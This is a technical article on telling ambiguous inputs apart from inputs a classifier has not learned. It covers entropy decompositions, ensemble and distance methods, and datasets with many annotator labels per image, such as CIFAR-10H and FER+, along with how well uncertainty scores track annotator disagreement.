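# Telling ambiguous inputs from unlearned inputs with labels from many annotators

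## Two reasons a classifier can be unsure

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and output a probability for each class when given a new input. The classifier is unsure when the probability is spread over several classes. The same output can have two different causes, and one aim of uncertainty quantification, the branch of machine learning that studies this uncertainty, is to tell them apart.

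A network that labels photographs as cat or dog might give two photographs the same output, 50% cat and 50% dog. The first is a badly blurred picture of a small animal at dusk. Of a hundred people shown it, fifty say cat and fifty say dog. It is an ambiguous input, meaning that competent people disagree about its label. The second is a sharp picture of a hairless cat. All hundred people say cat, but the training photographs contained no hairless cats, and the network has not learned to recognise them. This photograph is an unlearned input because the network's probabilities are far from the true ones.

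The difference matters to anyone trying to improve the network. A few hundred pictures of hairless cats, or a better network, would move the prediction for the hairless cat towards 100%. Neither would help with the blurred photo, where 50/50 is already the right answer. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls gathering more data futile when ambiguity is the only problem. However, *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision* (Gala) points out that ambiguity is irreducible only while the process that produces the images and labels stays fixed, so a less noisy camera sensor or more careful annotators can lower it.

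The difference also matters to anyone who has to act on the prediction. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a model that reads an X-ray and puts the chance that the bone needs a cast at 50%. The scan may be ambiguous, in which case it is probably sensible to take another one. Or the answer may be clear from the scan and the model has missed it, in which case a doctor only has to look at the scan.

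### True probabilities, predictions and regret

The true label probability $p(y \mid x)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen competent person gives input $x$ the label $y$. For the blurred photo, it is 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog. For the hairless cat, it is 1 for cat and 0 for dog. The network predicts 0.5 for each label in both cases.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains even for a predictor that knows the true class probabilities $p(y \mid x)$. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing them. *JUCAL* (2026) makes explicit that a model that knew the true probabilities for an input exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, however many classes were still possible. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the distinction with a weather forecaster who may be certain that the chance of rain is 50%,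 or may estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate is unreliable. Only the 20% forecast has epistemic uncertainty, even though it looks more decisive.

Regret measures the gap between prediction and truth as the prediction's expected loss minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction. With log loss, the loss in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the predicted probability of the label that came up. On the hairless cat, a 50/50 prediction always has a loss of 1 bit, while a prediction of 100% cat would have a loss of zero, so the regret of the 50/50 prediction is 1 bit. On the blurred photo, a 50/50 prediction also has a loss of 1 bit, but no other prediction has a lower expected loss, so its regret is zero.

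A network's output can look confident even on an unlearned input. If the network had given the hairless cat a 99% chance of being a dog, its regret would have been about 6.6 bits.

### Splitting the entropy of several predictions

A single set of label probabilities cannot show which kind of doubt lies behind it, because 50/50 is 50/50. The usual remedy is to produce several predictions for the same input, each of them plausible given the training data, and to see whether they agree. Call them $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and their average $\bar p$. The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$ measures how widely a prediction spreads over the labels: it is 0 bits when one label has all the probability and 1 bit for an even split between two. The entropy of the average then splits exactly into two parts:

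$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_y p_m(y)\log_2\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the average spread within the individual predictions. The epistemic term, called mutual information in information theory, measures how far the predictions lie from their average.

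Suppose an ensemble of ten networks classifies one photograph as cat or dog. If all ten give 50/50, the average prediction is 50/50 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the aleatoric term is 1 bit and the epistemic term is zero. If five members instead give 100% cat and five give 100% dog, the average and the total are unchanged, but each member's entropy is zero, so the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic term is 1 bit. If five members give 90/10 and five give 10/90, the total is still 1 bit, of which about 0.47 bits are aleatoric and about 0.53 are epistemic.

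Not everyone accepts mutual information as the right measure of ignorance. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* considers a learner that has narrowed the probability of "cat" to two possibilities, exactly 0 or exactly 1. Mutual information assigns this learner the maximum epistemic uncertainty, a full bit, but assigns only about 0.28 bits to a learner that has ruled nothing out. Wimmer and colleagues proposed axioms in 2023 under which epistemic uncertainty should instead peak when every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. By that standard, the learner with two candidates has little left to learn. The mutual information scores seem somewhat odd if "epistemic" means how little the learner knows, but less so if it means how much the learner's prediction could improve, which is what regret measures.

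### Where the several predictions come from

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty, covering the main families. The most direct is a deep ensemble, which consists of several networks of the same kind, typically trained from different random starting weights. Each network makes its own prediction, and the formula applies without changes.

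Monte Carlo dropout uses only one network. It switches off a random selection of the network's internal units, records the prediction, and repeats this with a new selection each time. This produces slightly different predictions but requires running the network many times.

Evidential networks need only one run to output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of label probabilities. If the distribution is broad, many sets of label probabilities remain plausible. Every term of the entropy decomposition has an exact formula.

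A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process) uses an approximate Gaussian process as the output layer of a neural network. It also applies spectral normalisation, a constraint on the network's weights that helps keep very different inputs from getting similar internal representations.

Density and distance methods do not use a set of predictions. The Mahalanobis method fits bell-shaped clusters to the network's internal representations of the training images and scores a new image by its distance from them. DDU (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty) combines a density of this kind with spectral normalisation. Both give a single number, so there is nothing to decompose. The number reflects whether the training data contained anything similar, which is good evidence about the network's ignorance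 but not a direct measure of it, since a network can get an unfamiliar image right or a familiar-looking one wrong.

### Two meanings of "epistemic"

So far "epistemic" has covered two ideas that the literature often conflates. The first is reducibility, meaning that epistemic uncertainty is whatever more training data would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey organises the field around this idea. The second is distance, meaning that epistemic uncertainty is how far the prediction lies from $p(y \mid x)$. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) takes this view and proposes estimating the regret, which is a predictor's expected loss minus the lowest achievable loss. The two ideas agree for the hairless cat, because the prediction's expected loss is one bit higher than it could be and more photographs would close the gap.

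The two meanings differ when the uncertainty has a cause other than missing data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty by cause into imperfect training, finite data, a model family that does not contain the truth, and a shift between the training data and the data the model meets in use. Collecting more data reduces the finite-data part, but a model family that leaves out the truth stays wrong even with infinite data. That leftover error is epistemic under the distance meaning but not under the reducibility meaning, so some researchers count it as aleatoric. This seems wrong, because a network too small to represent hairless cats would then have aleatoric uncertainty about a picture on which a hundred people agree.

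*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) separates the ideas with a small example. Inputs come in two types, 0 and 1. A hidden fair coin, flipped once, fixes the label of every type-1 input. Each type-0 label is a fresh, independent coin flip, and all the training data are of type 0. A model can only predict 50/50 for a type-1 input, however many training examples it sees, because none of them carries any information about the hidden coin. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit at every sample size, but a single labelled type-1 example would reveal the coin and reduce it to zero. So mutual information and "removable by more training data" cannot both define epistemic uncertainty. Even if "more data" includes data from elsewhere, the two still differ, because reducibility then depends on which data one is allowed to collect. The distance meaning still applies in this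 case, since the right prediction is 0 or 1 and the model gives 0.5, so the regret is 1 bit.

Mutual information is closer to distance than to reducibility, but it reflects the regret a model expects, which can differ greatly from its actual regret. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that mutual information equals expected regret under log loss for a Bayesian model, which weighs every candidate by how well it fits the data and the model's prior assumptions. The ensemble example shows why. If half of the ten members are certain of cat and half of dog, and one member is right but nobody knows which, then predicting the 50/50 average gives a log loss exactly 1 bit higher than following the right member.

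This holds only if one of the candidates is right. Suppose all ten members give the hairless cat 50/50 because none was trained on one. The formula returns 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, while the true regret is 1 bit. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, produced this kind of failure in an experiment where they knew the truth. They trained a deep ensemble on points from a curve that is hard to learn and nearly free of noise on the left, and simple but noisy on the right. On the left, the networks did not recover the curve, yet the ensemble's epistemic estimate was low and its aleatoric estimate was too high, because the networks' noise estimate included their own systematic error.

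Mutual information has weaknesses besides shared error. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested it as a forecast of how much a model's entropy would fall with unlimited data. Even for very simple models that could do exact Bayesian updating and were sure to reach the truth eventually, the forecast could be far off when the training set was small. The forecast relies on the model's own predictions of future data, which are poor when the model has little data to learn from. For ensembles, Young proves that under one kind of training the members' disagreement shrinks to zero while the real epistemic term stays positive, and that under another the disagreement is leftover noise from the random starting weights, at a scale the engineer sets.

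### One label per photograph

All these estimates come from inside the model. Checking them directly would mean comparing the prediction with $p(y \mid x)$, which ordinary datasets don't allow because they give one label per input. If an annotator labeled the blurred photo "cat", it has the same label as the hairless cat, and the dataset doesn't record that half of all people would have said "dog". Paplhám and colleagues give this as the reason researchers have mostly judged epistemic estimates by substitute tasks, such as out-of-distribution detection and active learning. In out-of-distribution detection, researchers use the score to pick out inputs from a different source than the training data. In active learning, they use it to choose which inputs to label next.

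The standard calibration check, which pools many inputs, does not distinguish the two reasons either. If a model is calibrated, half of the inputs it gives a 50% chance of being cats turn out to be cats. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with coins. A model may give heads 50% because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish two coins with opposite biases, and it is calibrated either way. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) uses the term "grouping loss" for the error that calibration measures miss here, which comes from differences among inputs that share a prediction. If a model gives every photo a 50% chance of being a cat, the check gives the same result for blurred photos with one label each, half of them "cat", as for sharp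 photos of which half show cats and half show dogs. Distinguishing the two sets requires asking a second person to label the same photos.

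## What datasets with many labels per input record

Some researchers have asked several people, sometimes fifty or more, to label the same photograph. If 35 of 50 annotators call a picture a cat and 15 call it a dog, the vote shares of 0.7 and 0.3 form the annotator distribution, an estimate of the true label probabilities $p(y \mid x)$. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "first-order data" for inputs paired with their true label distributions, and gives aggregated annotations as a practical source of such data. The estimate is imperfect because the votes are only a sample and people also disagree for reasons other than ambiguity.

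### How researchers collected the labels

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected votes on its 10,000 test images to make CIFAR-10H. They recruited 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. After a training phase, each person sorted 200 pictures by clicking one of ten labels arranged around each picture. The label positions differed from person to person. The researchers asked for speed and accuracy but set no time limit. They showed an obvious picture every 20 trials to check attention, and dropped the 14 people who scored below 75% on these pictures, which left 511,400 votes.

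CIFAR-10N covers the 50,000 training images instead. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) gave each set of ten pictures to three workers, with two minutes per set and a bonus for those who completed many sets. They wanted to capture the mistakes that ordinary paid labelling produces, so they rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, such as giving the same class every time.

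ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many for an annotator to choose from, so its makers searched the internet for pictures of each class and asked people whether that class was present. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the 50,000 validation images and called the new labels ReaL, for "reassessed labels". They took candidate labels from six image classifiers and added the original label. They kept the original label without asking anyone when all six classifiers agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for human raters. Five raters judged each candidate label, answering "yes" or "no" if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. A statistical method estimated each rater's error rates and used the five answers to decide whether to keep the label. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth answer because it drew indirectly on expert websites.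 ReaL gives a set of accepted labels for each of 46,837 images rather than a distribution of annotators' answers, but the raters' individual answers are public.

Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) created FER+ by relabelling an existing collection of small greyscale face photographs by emotion, as described in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*. At first they stopped collecting labels for a face as soon as two people agreed, but the labels were poor, so they had ten people label each face. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports that some faces in the dataset have as few as three votes.

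| Dataset | Question | Answers allowed | Quality check | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Which class is this? | one of 10 classes | obvious pictures, 75% cut-off | 47–63 per image, 51 on average |
| CIFAR-10N | Which class is this? | one of 10 classes | rejection of patterned answers | 3 per image |
| ImageNet-ReaL | Is each of these labels present? | yes, no or maybe, for up to 8 labels at a time | estimated error rates for each rater | 5 answers per candidate label, for about half of the images |
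| FER+ | Which emotion does this face show? | one of 8 emotions | test questions with known answers | 3–10 per face |

Three other collections come up often. The data-centric image classification suite (DCIC), from *Is one annotation enough?* (2022), combines ten real-world image datasets from different fields, all with several annotations per image. APPA-REAL contains photographs of people, each with the person's real age and, on average, about 38 guesses of that age. ChaosNLI is a language dataset with 100 labels for each pair of sentences. For most pairs, annotators decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

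### Sampling error

Suppose that 70% of all potential annotators would call a picture a cat. With $n$ independent votes, the recorded share has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}},$$

which is about 0.065 for 50 votes and 0.145 for 10. So with 50 votes the recorded share will usually fall between 0.57 and 0.83, and with 10 it could easily be 0.5 or 0.9. Three votes can only give shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

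With only a few votes, an ambiguous picture can also look unambiguous. If the true split is 90/10, three annotators all agree with probability $0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 0.73$. Ten annotators all agree 35% of the time, and 51 agree about once in 200 cases. Even when the split is 70/30, three annotators agree 37% of the time. Wei and colleagues report that all three workers agreed on 60.27% of the CIFAR-10N pictures, an unknown number of which must be ambiguous.

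The most popular label is more stable than the exact share of votes each label gets, but identifying it reliably still takes several votes. Barsoum and colleagues took the majority of ten votes as the reference for 10,000 faces and checked how often smaller groups reached the same answer. Three taggers matched it 46% of the time, five about 67% and seven over 80%. These figures are little help in judging whether ten votes are enough, because the reference is itself the majority of ten votes.

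### Why few votes make inputs look too clear

To summarise an image's ambiguity in one number, researchers often use the entropy of its vote shares. With few votes, this number is too low on average. Entropy is a concave function of the vote shares, so a chance shift towards agreement lowers it more than an equal shift towards an even split raises it.

The 90/10 picture has a true entropy of 0.47 bits. Three votes on it are unanimous 73% of the time, which gives an estimated entropy of zero, and split two to one the rest of the time, which gives 0.92 bits. The average estimate is $0.27 \times 0.92 \approx 0.25$ bits, about half the true value. Ten votes give 0.38 bits on average and fifty give 0.45.

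A classical remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds $(m-1)/(2n)$ nats to the entropy, where $m$ is the number of labels with at least one vote and $n$ is the number of votes. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The correction works well with fifty votes, where it adds only about 0.014 bits for two labels. It fails with three votes, because a unanimous picture has $m = 1$ and gets no correction, while a two-to-one split rises to 1.16 bits, above the 1-bit maximum for two labels.

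The bias matters most when the number of votes varies within a dataset. A FER+ face with three votes will look clearer, on average, than an equally ambiguous face with ten. Barsoum and colleagues also treated the rarest emotions as outliers, set their counts to zero and rescaled the rest, which lowers the entropy further. Random error remains even when every input has the same number of votes. Even if a model predicted the true probabilities exactly, the entropies of its predictions would not correlate perfectly with entropies computed from three votes.

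### A range of ambiguity values in place of one number

Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, propose to estimate ambiguity with a method that keeps track of how few votes there are. They define ambiguity as the probability that an annotator declares the task unsolvable, or else gives a different answer from a second annotator who considers it solvable. Let $q_k$ be the probability of answer $k$ and $q_{cs}$ the probability of "can't solve". The definition then works out as

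$$\text{amb}(q) = 1 - \frac{1}{1-q_{cs}} \sum_k q_k^2,$$

where the sum leaves out "can't solve". If everyone answers "can't solve", they set the ambiguity to 1. If nobody does, it is simply the chance that two annotators disagree, which is 0.18 for a 90/10 split and 0.5 for an even split. Because 0.5 may seem low for a picture that divides people equally, they also offer a rescaled version that reaches 1. The rescaled values rise quickly, and an 80/20 split already scores 0.64.

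Again, putting the recorded vote shares into the formula gives values that are too low on average. Klugmann and Kondermann prove that the bias is negative unless all annotators would give the same answer, and that it shrinks steadily as the number of votes grows. When "can't solve" never occurs, the bias is $-\text{amb}/n$, so the estimate is on average a third too low with three votes and 2% too low with fifty. Multiplying the estimate by $n/(n-1)$ would then remove the average error, but a picture with unanimous votes would still score zero.

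Their Bayesian method handles that case. It starts from a Dirichlet distribution, the kind of distribution over label probabilities that evidential networks output. Setting its parameter for each answer to 1 makes all sets of probabilities equally plausible at the start. Each vote then adds 1 to the parameter of the chosen answer. To see how precisely the votes determine the input's ambiguity, one draws many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and computes the ambiguity of each. The mean and variance of the ambiguity also have exact formulas.

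For a task with the answers "cat", "dog" and "can't solve", the expected ambiguity before any votes is 0.56. Three votes for "cat" lower it to 0.39, and fifty lower it to about 0.06. Ambiguity calculated from vote shares alone is zero in both cases, although three votes are much weaker evidence than fifty.

The starting assumption has a large influence when there are few votes or many classes. With ten classes, setting each class's parameter to 1 is like adding ten imaginary votes, one per class. If all 51 annotators agreed on a CIFAR-10H picture, the winning label's expected share would then be only 52/61, or 85%. With a tenth of an imaginary vote per class, its share would be 98%, which seems more believable for a photograph of an everyday object. Klugmann and Kondermann acknowledge that no choice is best everywhere and use 1 as a compromise.

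The remaining uncertainty, which they call epistemic, is about how a population of annotators would vote, not about what a network has learned. Their model also treats annotators as interchangeable. More votes would narrow the range of ambiguity values but wouldn't show why the annotators disagreed.

### What vote shares contain besides ambiguity

CIFAR-10N happens to show how much labels can depend on who gives them. Wei and colleagues divided the 50,000 pictures at random into ten batches, so the batches should be about equally ambiguous. But the three workers who labeled each picture agreed on 70.0% of the pictures in one batch and only 40.2% in another. With 5,000 pictures in each batch, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than two or three percentage points. Wei and colleagues suspect that more workers gave careless or malicious answers in the second batch.

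CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N differ in a similar way. About 5% of individual votes in CIFAR-10H contradict the original CIFAR-10 label, compared with about 18% in CIFAR-10N, even though the pictures come from the same collection. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the controls in CIFAR-10H. Removing inattentive participants can't explain much of it, since Peterson and colleagues removed only 14 people out of 2,571. Haste can't explain it either, because both groups averaged between four and five seconds per picture. Pay could explain part of it, since CIFAR-10H participants earned about 7.5 cents per ten pictures, while CIFAR-10N workers earned 3 cents plus a possible bonus. The training phase and regular checks in CIFAR-10H may also have made people more careful. The same picture would probably get a different annotator distribution under the two procedures.

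Some wrong votes are misclicks. If annotators misclicked 2% of the time on clear pictures, all 51 votes would agree on only about 36% of those pictures. Singh and Pakrashi found that annotators were unanimous on 35.7% of the CIFAR-10H images. A small misclick rate could therefore produce that figure even if no picture were ambiguous, so one dissenting vote out of 51 is weak evidence of ambiguity.

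However, slips don't explain all the wrong votes. If the 5% of wrong votes fell evenly on all pictures, only about 7% of pictures would be unanimous. More are, so the wrong votes must cluster on certain pictures. Singh and Pakrashi also found that the second most common label tends to be a similar class, such as horse for deer or dog for cat. Stray clicks would have scattered over all the classes, especially since the positions of the labels differed between participants.

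**Unfamiliar classes.** Annotators can only choose correctly between classes they can tell apart. ImageNet has many closely related animal classes, and Beyer and colleagues found that non-experts often can't distinguish them. CIFAR-100N, the 100-class companion to CIFAR-10N, has one human label per picture, and about 40% of these labels are wrong. For shrews, pine trees and streetcars, the most common label was the wrong class. More votes from the same kind of worker would make these wrong answers look more certain.

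**Badly matched classes.** Annotators sometimes disagree because of the list of labels. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which nobody can reliably tell apart, and many of its pictures show several objects. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the validation set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found that 33.3% of the images have more than one correct label and 3.8% show nothing in any of the 1,000 classes. If annotators had to pick one label for a picture of a monitor on a desk, they might split evenly even though they all knew what the picture shows. Volkov and colleagues add that problems with the class definitions appear only during labelling, so one pass is not enough for a dataset this large.

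*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes an experiment with 10,000 ImageNet pictures in which annotators chose among several candidate labels instead of confirming or rejecting a single one. Gala's summary of the paper notes that people answered the two kinds of question significantly differently. A proposed label can seem acceptable until a better one appears beside it. Beyer and colleagues give the example of a school bus labeled "passenger car".

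Instructions can also suppress disagreement. Gala cites Aroyo and Welty's argument that very precise guidelines raise agreement without raising quality, because they push annotators into choices they may not believe in. High agreement under such guidelines therefore doesn't prove that the inputs are clear.

**Low resolution.** Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its tiny pictures make people disagree. People make so few errors on large, sharp pictures with distinct classes that a small number of votes would show little variation. Disagreement caused by missing detail is real ambiguity if the input $x$ is the 32-by-32 picture, because nobody can recover the detail from those pixels. A sharper photograph of the same animal might not be ambiguous. Good results on CIFAR-10H are therefore mainly evidence that a method can handle blurred pictures, and it may not do as well on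 classes that overlap.

CIFAR-10H, CIFAR-10N and FER+ require one answer, with no option for "unsure". Annotators who can't recognise a picture have to guess, and their guesses favour some classes over others. Wei and colleagues found that workers chose "automobile" more often than "truck" and "horse" more often than "deer", although the classes are equally common. An unreadable picture may therefore get lopsided votes that look like moderate confidence in one class.

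Asking each annotator to choose only one label can also hide a mixture of emotions. A face can be both happy and surprised, but if every annotator considers happiness the stronger emotion, the vote is unanimous. Barsoum and colleagues therefore did not expect the votes to match the mix of emotions in the face. Letting annotators state their confidence only partly helps. Gala describes a study in which more than 100 people outlined objects in murky underwater pictures and rated their own confidence. The ratings were noisy and depended heavily on what people already knew.

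When all the annotators make the same mistake, their labels show no disagreement. Wei and colleagues report that all three workers agreed with one another on 60.27% of the CIFAR-10N pictures, and that all three chose the original label on 59.79%. So on about 0.5% of the pictures, roughly 240, all three agreed on a label that contradicted the original. In APPA-REAL, too, a hundred people could guess within a year of each other and all be ten years off. More guesses would make the estimate of apparent age more precise without bringing it closer to the real age.

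A split vote can come from lasting differences between people or from each person wavering. If 70% of people always read a slight frown as anger and the other 30% always read it as a neutral expression, the votes will split 70/30. They will split the same way if every person answers "anger" seven times out of ten. Only asking the same people again would separate the two cases. The difference matters when a new team recruits different annotators, because only the first split depends on the mix of people.

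Who does the labelling can shift the answers. Kim and Wallraven (2021), in *Label quality in AffectNet*, had 13 people relabel difficult faces from a large collection in which each face originally had one annotator. The new labels moved significantly towards "neutral" and "happy". In CIFAR-10N, some workers labelled far more pictures than others (mean 201, standard deviation 329), so the habits of a few people affect a large part of the dataset.

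### Whether vote shares are ground truth

The entropy of human votes has the same weakness as the entropy of a single prediction. A 50/50 vote may come from a picture that nobody could label with confidence, or from people who don't know the answer to a clear question. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, acknowledge this weakness and describe vote entropy as a measure of total uncertainty, but still use it as their yardstick. They assume that the annotators' ignorance is low because most of the pictures show everyday objects such as cars and airplanes.

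That assumption is plausible for CIFAR-10, but not for closely related species. A hundred members of the public might split evenly between two species when labeling a sharp photograph of a snake, while a hundred snake experts all name the same one. If a network gives the correct species a probability of 100%, an evaluation that treats the public's vote shares as the truth would count that correct prediction as an error.

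One reply is to redefine the target $p(y \mid x)$ as the probability that a random member of this population of annotators, working under this procedure, would choose label $y$. Vote shares then estimate the target directly and differ from it only by sampling error. Slips, guesses and ignorance are part of the process that produces the labels, so a perfect predictor would reproduce them. Peterson and colleagues come close to this position when they argue that, for natural images, researchers must rely on people for a good estimate of $p(y \mid x)$.

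The reply is consistent, and it suits questions such as which emotion a face seems to show, where people's judgements are most of what there is to predict. It is much less satisfactory for identifying a species or a disease. A doctor wants to know what the patient has, and untrained annotators' guesses matter only if they help to determine that. In such cases an expert can check a sample of the data, as Gala reports for 504 pictures from a collection of skin photographs. A dermatologist judged 69.0% of them to be diagnostic of the labelled condition, 3.4% to be wrongly labelled, and 19.2% to be only potentially diagnostic, needing further tests. The pictures in this last group are ambiguous even to an expert, which a vote among non-experts could not have established.

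Redefining the target also makes it harder to test what a network has learned. The original CIFAR-10 labels came from the search terms used to collect the pictures, and paid students, not Mechanical Turk workers, removed the pictures that did not fit. With unlimited training data of this kind, a sufficiently flexible network would approach the label probabilities that this procedure produces, which contain far fewer slips than the CIFAR-10H votes. The distance between the network's output and the CIFAR-10H vote shares therefore reflects both what the network has failed to learn and how differently the two groups of people label. More training data would reduce only the part due to the network. FER+ largely avoids the problem because its training and test faces both have crowd votes collected in the same way.

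## Do uncertainty scores rise where annotators disagree?

The simplest way to use vote shares is to rank the same images twice, once by the entropy of their annotator distributions and once by a model's uncertainty score, and compare the two orders. Most studies use the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For $n$ images without ties it is

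$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of image $i$. Suppose that five photographs run A, B, C, D, E from clearest to most ambiguous by the annotators' votes, and A, C, B, E, D by a network's score. Four of them are one place off, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Only the order counts, so a network that is far too confident about every image can still get a perfect correlation.

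An aleatoric score should correlate with annotator entropy, but an epistemic score should do so only to the extent that the model has also learned the ambiguous images badly. It probably has to some extent. Suppose a network learns from 25 training photos of a certain kind, each with one label, how often people call such photos "cat". If everyone calls them cats, all 25 labels are "cat" and the estimate is exact. If people split evenly, the share of "cat" labels has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 25} = 0.1$, so the network's estimate will usually be somewhat wrong. A positive correlation for an epistemic score is therefore not in itself a mistake, but researchers disagree about how large it should be.

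### Why even a perfect score falls short of 1

Mucsányi and colleagues point out that ties in annotator entropy keep the highest possible correlation below 1. If a share $t$ of the images has zero entropy and the rest all have different entropies, the maximum is $\sqrt{1-t^3}$. About 36% of the images in CIFAR-10H have unanimous votes, so these ties lower the maximum only to 0.98.

Noise in the votes lowers the correlation much more. Suppose that 80% of the images in a dataset are equally clear, and that their vote entropies differ only because of stray clicks. No network can predict stray clicks, so its ranking of these images will be unrelated to the annotators' ranking. Even if it places every ambiguous image above every clear one and ranks the ambiguous images perfectly, the correlation will be only $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.49$. If half of the images are clear, it can reach 0.88. Nobody knows the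 real share for CIFAR-10H, so we can't correct for this exactly, but a low correlation on a dataset of mostly clear images is weaker evidence about the model than it seems.

### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

The benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues is the usual starting point. They tested eighteen of their nineteen methods on ImageNet, all with the same kind of network, and left out one that ran into memory problems at that size. Where a method gives several predictions, they tried up to fourteen ways of combining these into one uncertainty score and kept the best. The results therefore show how well a method's best score can follow annotator entropy, and that score may not be the term that theory calls aleatoric.

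The uncertainty scores of almost all methods had a correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the entropy of the ImageNet-ReaL labels. No method was clearly best, and newer or more elaborate methods had no clear advantage. Even this moderate correlation may come partly from how ReaL was labeled, because it has no human answers for the images on which six classifiers agreed with the original label. If those images are counted as having zero entropy, the correlation partly reflects that a classifier tends to be confident on images where six others agreed.

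Scores from the distance-based Mahalanobis method had a correlation of about zero with annotator disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues count this as a strength, because an epistemic score should not depend on ambiguity. They suggest pairing the method with the prediction entropy of an ordinary network, because the two scores have a correlation of only 0.15. That is promising, but a score can be unrelated to ambiguity without measuring what the model hasn't learned. In this benchmark, the Mahalanobis method learned its final weights from a set of normal and artificially corrupted images. It was the best method at recognising corruption of the same strength but lost its lead when the researchers made the corruption one step stronger, so it may only have learned what the original corruption looks like.

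The entropy decomposition did worse than this pair. Twelve methods produce the multiple predictions it needs, and for all twelve the aleatoric and epistemic terms had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. This is partly arithmetic, because neither term can be negative and the two add up to the total entropy, so both must be close to zero whenever the average prediction is nearly certain. In a dataset with many easy images, that alone puts the same images at the bottom of both rankings.

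### Eight networks that agree where people do not

Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight pretrained image networks from three families on CIFAR-10 and FER+. They used two scores for each network, the entropy of its prediction and the probability of its top class. The correlations between these scores and annotator entropy ranged in absolute value from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropies of all eight networks raised the correlations slightly, to 0.36 and 0.57. Singh and Pakrashi conclude that model uncertainty largely fails to track human ambiguity.

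Its most striking result is that on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight networks predict the same class but the annotators disagree, meaning that at least one of about 51 votes differs from the rest. If annotators slipped on just 1% of votes, about 40% of perfectly clear images would lose their unanimous vote. The networks agreed on 8,354 images, and the annotators disagreed on 5,044 of these, or 60%. A slip rate of 1.8% would produce that share even if all 8,354 images were perfectly clear. Slips can't be the whole explanation, because the wrong votes in CIFAR-10H cluster on certain images, but they could account for much of the 50.4%.

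A second problem would remain even if annotators never made mistakes. Agreement on the top class doesn't show that the networks have missed the ambiguity, because perfect networks would also agree on the top class for nearly every ambiguous image. For example, if eight networks all correctly predicted a split of 70% cat and 30% dog, the top class for all of them would be "cat". The class the networks agreed on was also almost always right, and only 8 of the 5,044 images were misclassified by most of the networks.

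On FER+, slips are a much weaker explanation. All eight networks agreed on 2,010 faces, but annotators disagreed on 1,195 (59%) of them. If these faces were all clear, annotators would have to slip on more than 8% of their votes to disagree this often, since each face has at most ten votes. The point about top classes still applies, so the probabilities are better evidence than the predicted classes. Singh and Pakrashi also looked at the images for which the networks' average top probability was above 95%. On FER+, the annotators' mean entropy for these faces is about what one dissenting vote in ten would give, so the networks seem somewhat overconfident. On CIFAR-10H, the mean lies between the values for one and two stray votes in 51, which is roughly the disagreement to expect when the top probability is 95% to 98%.

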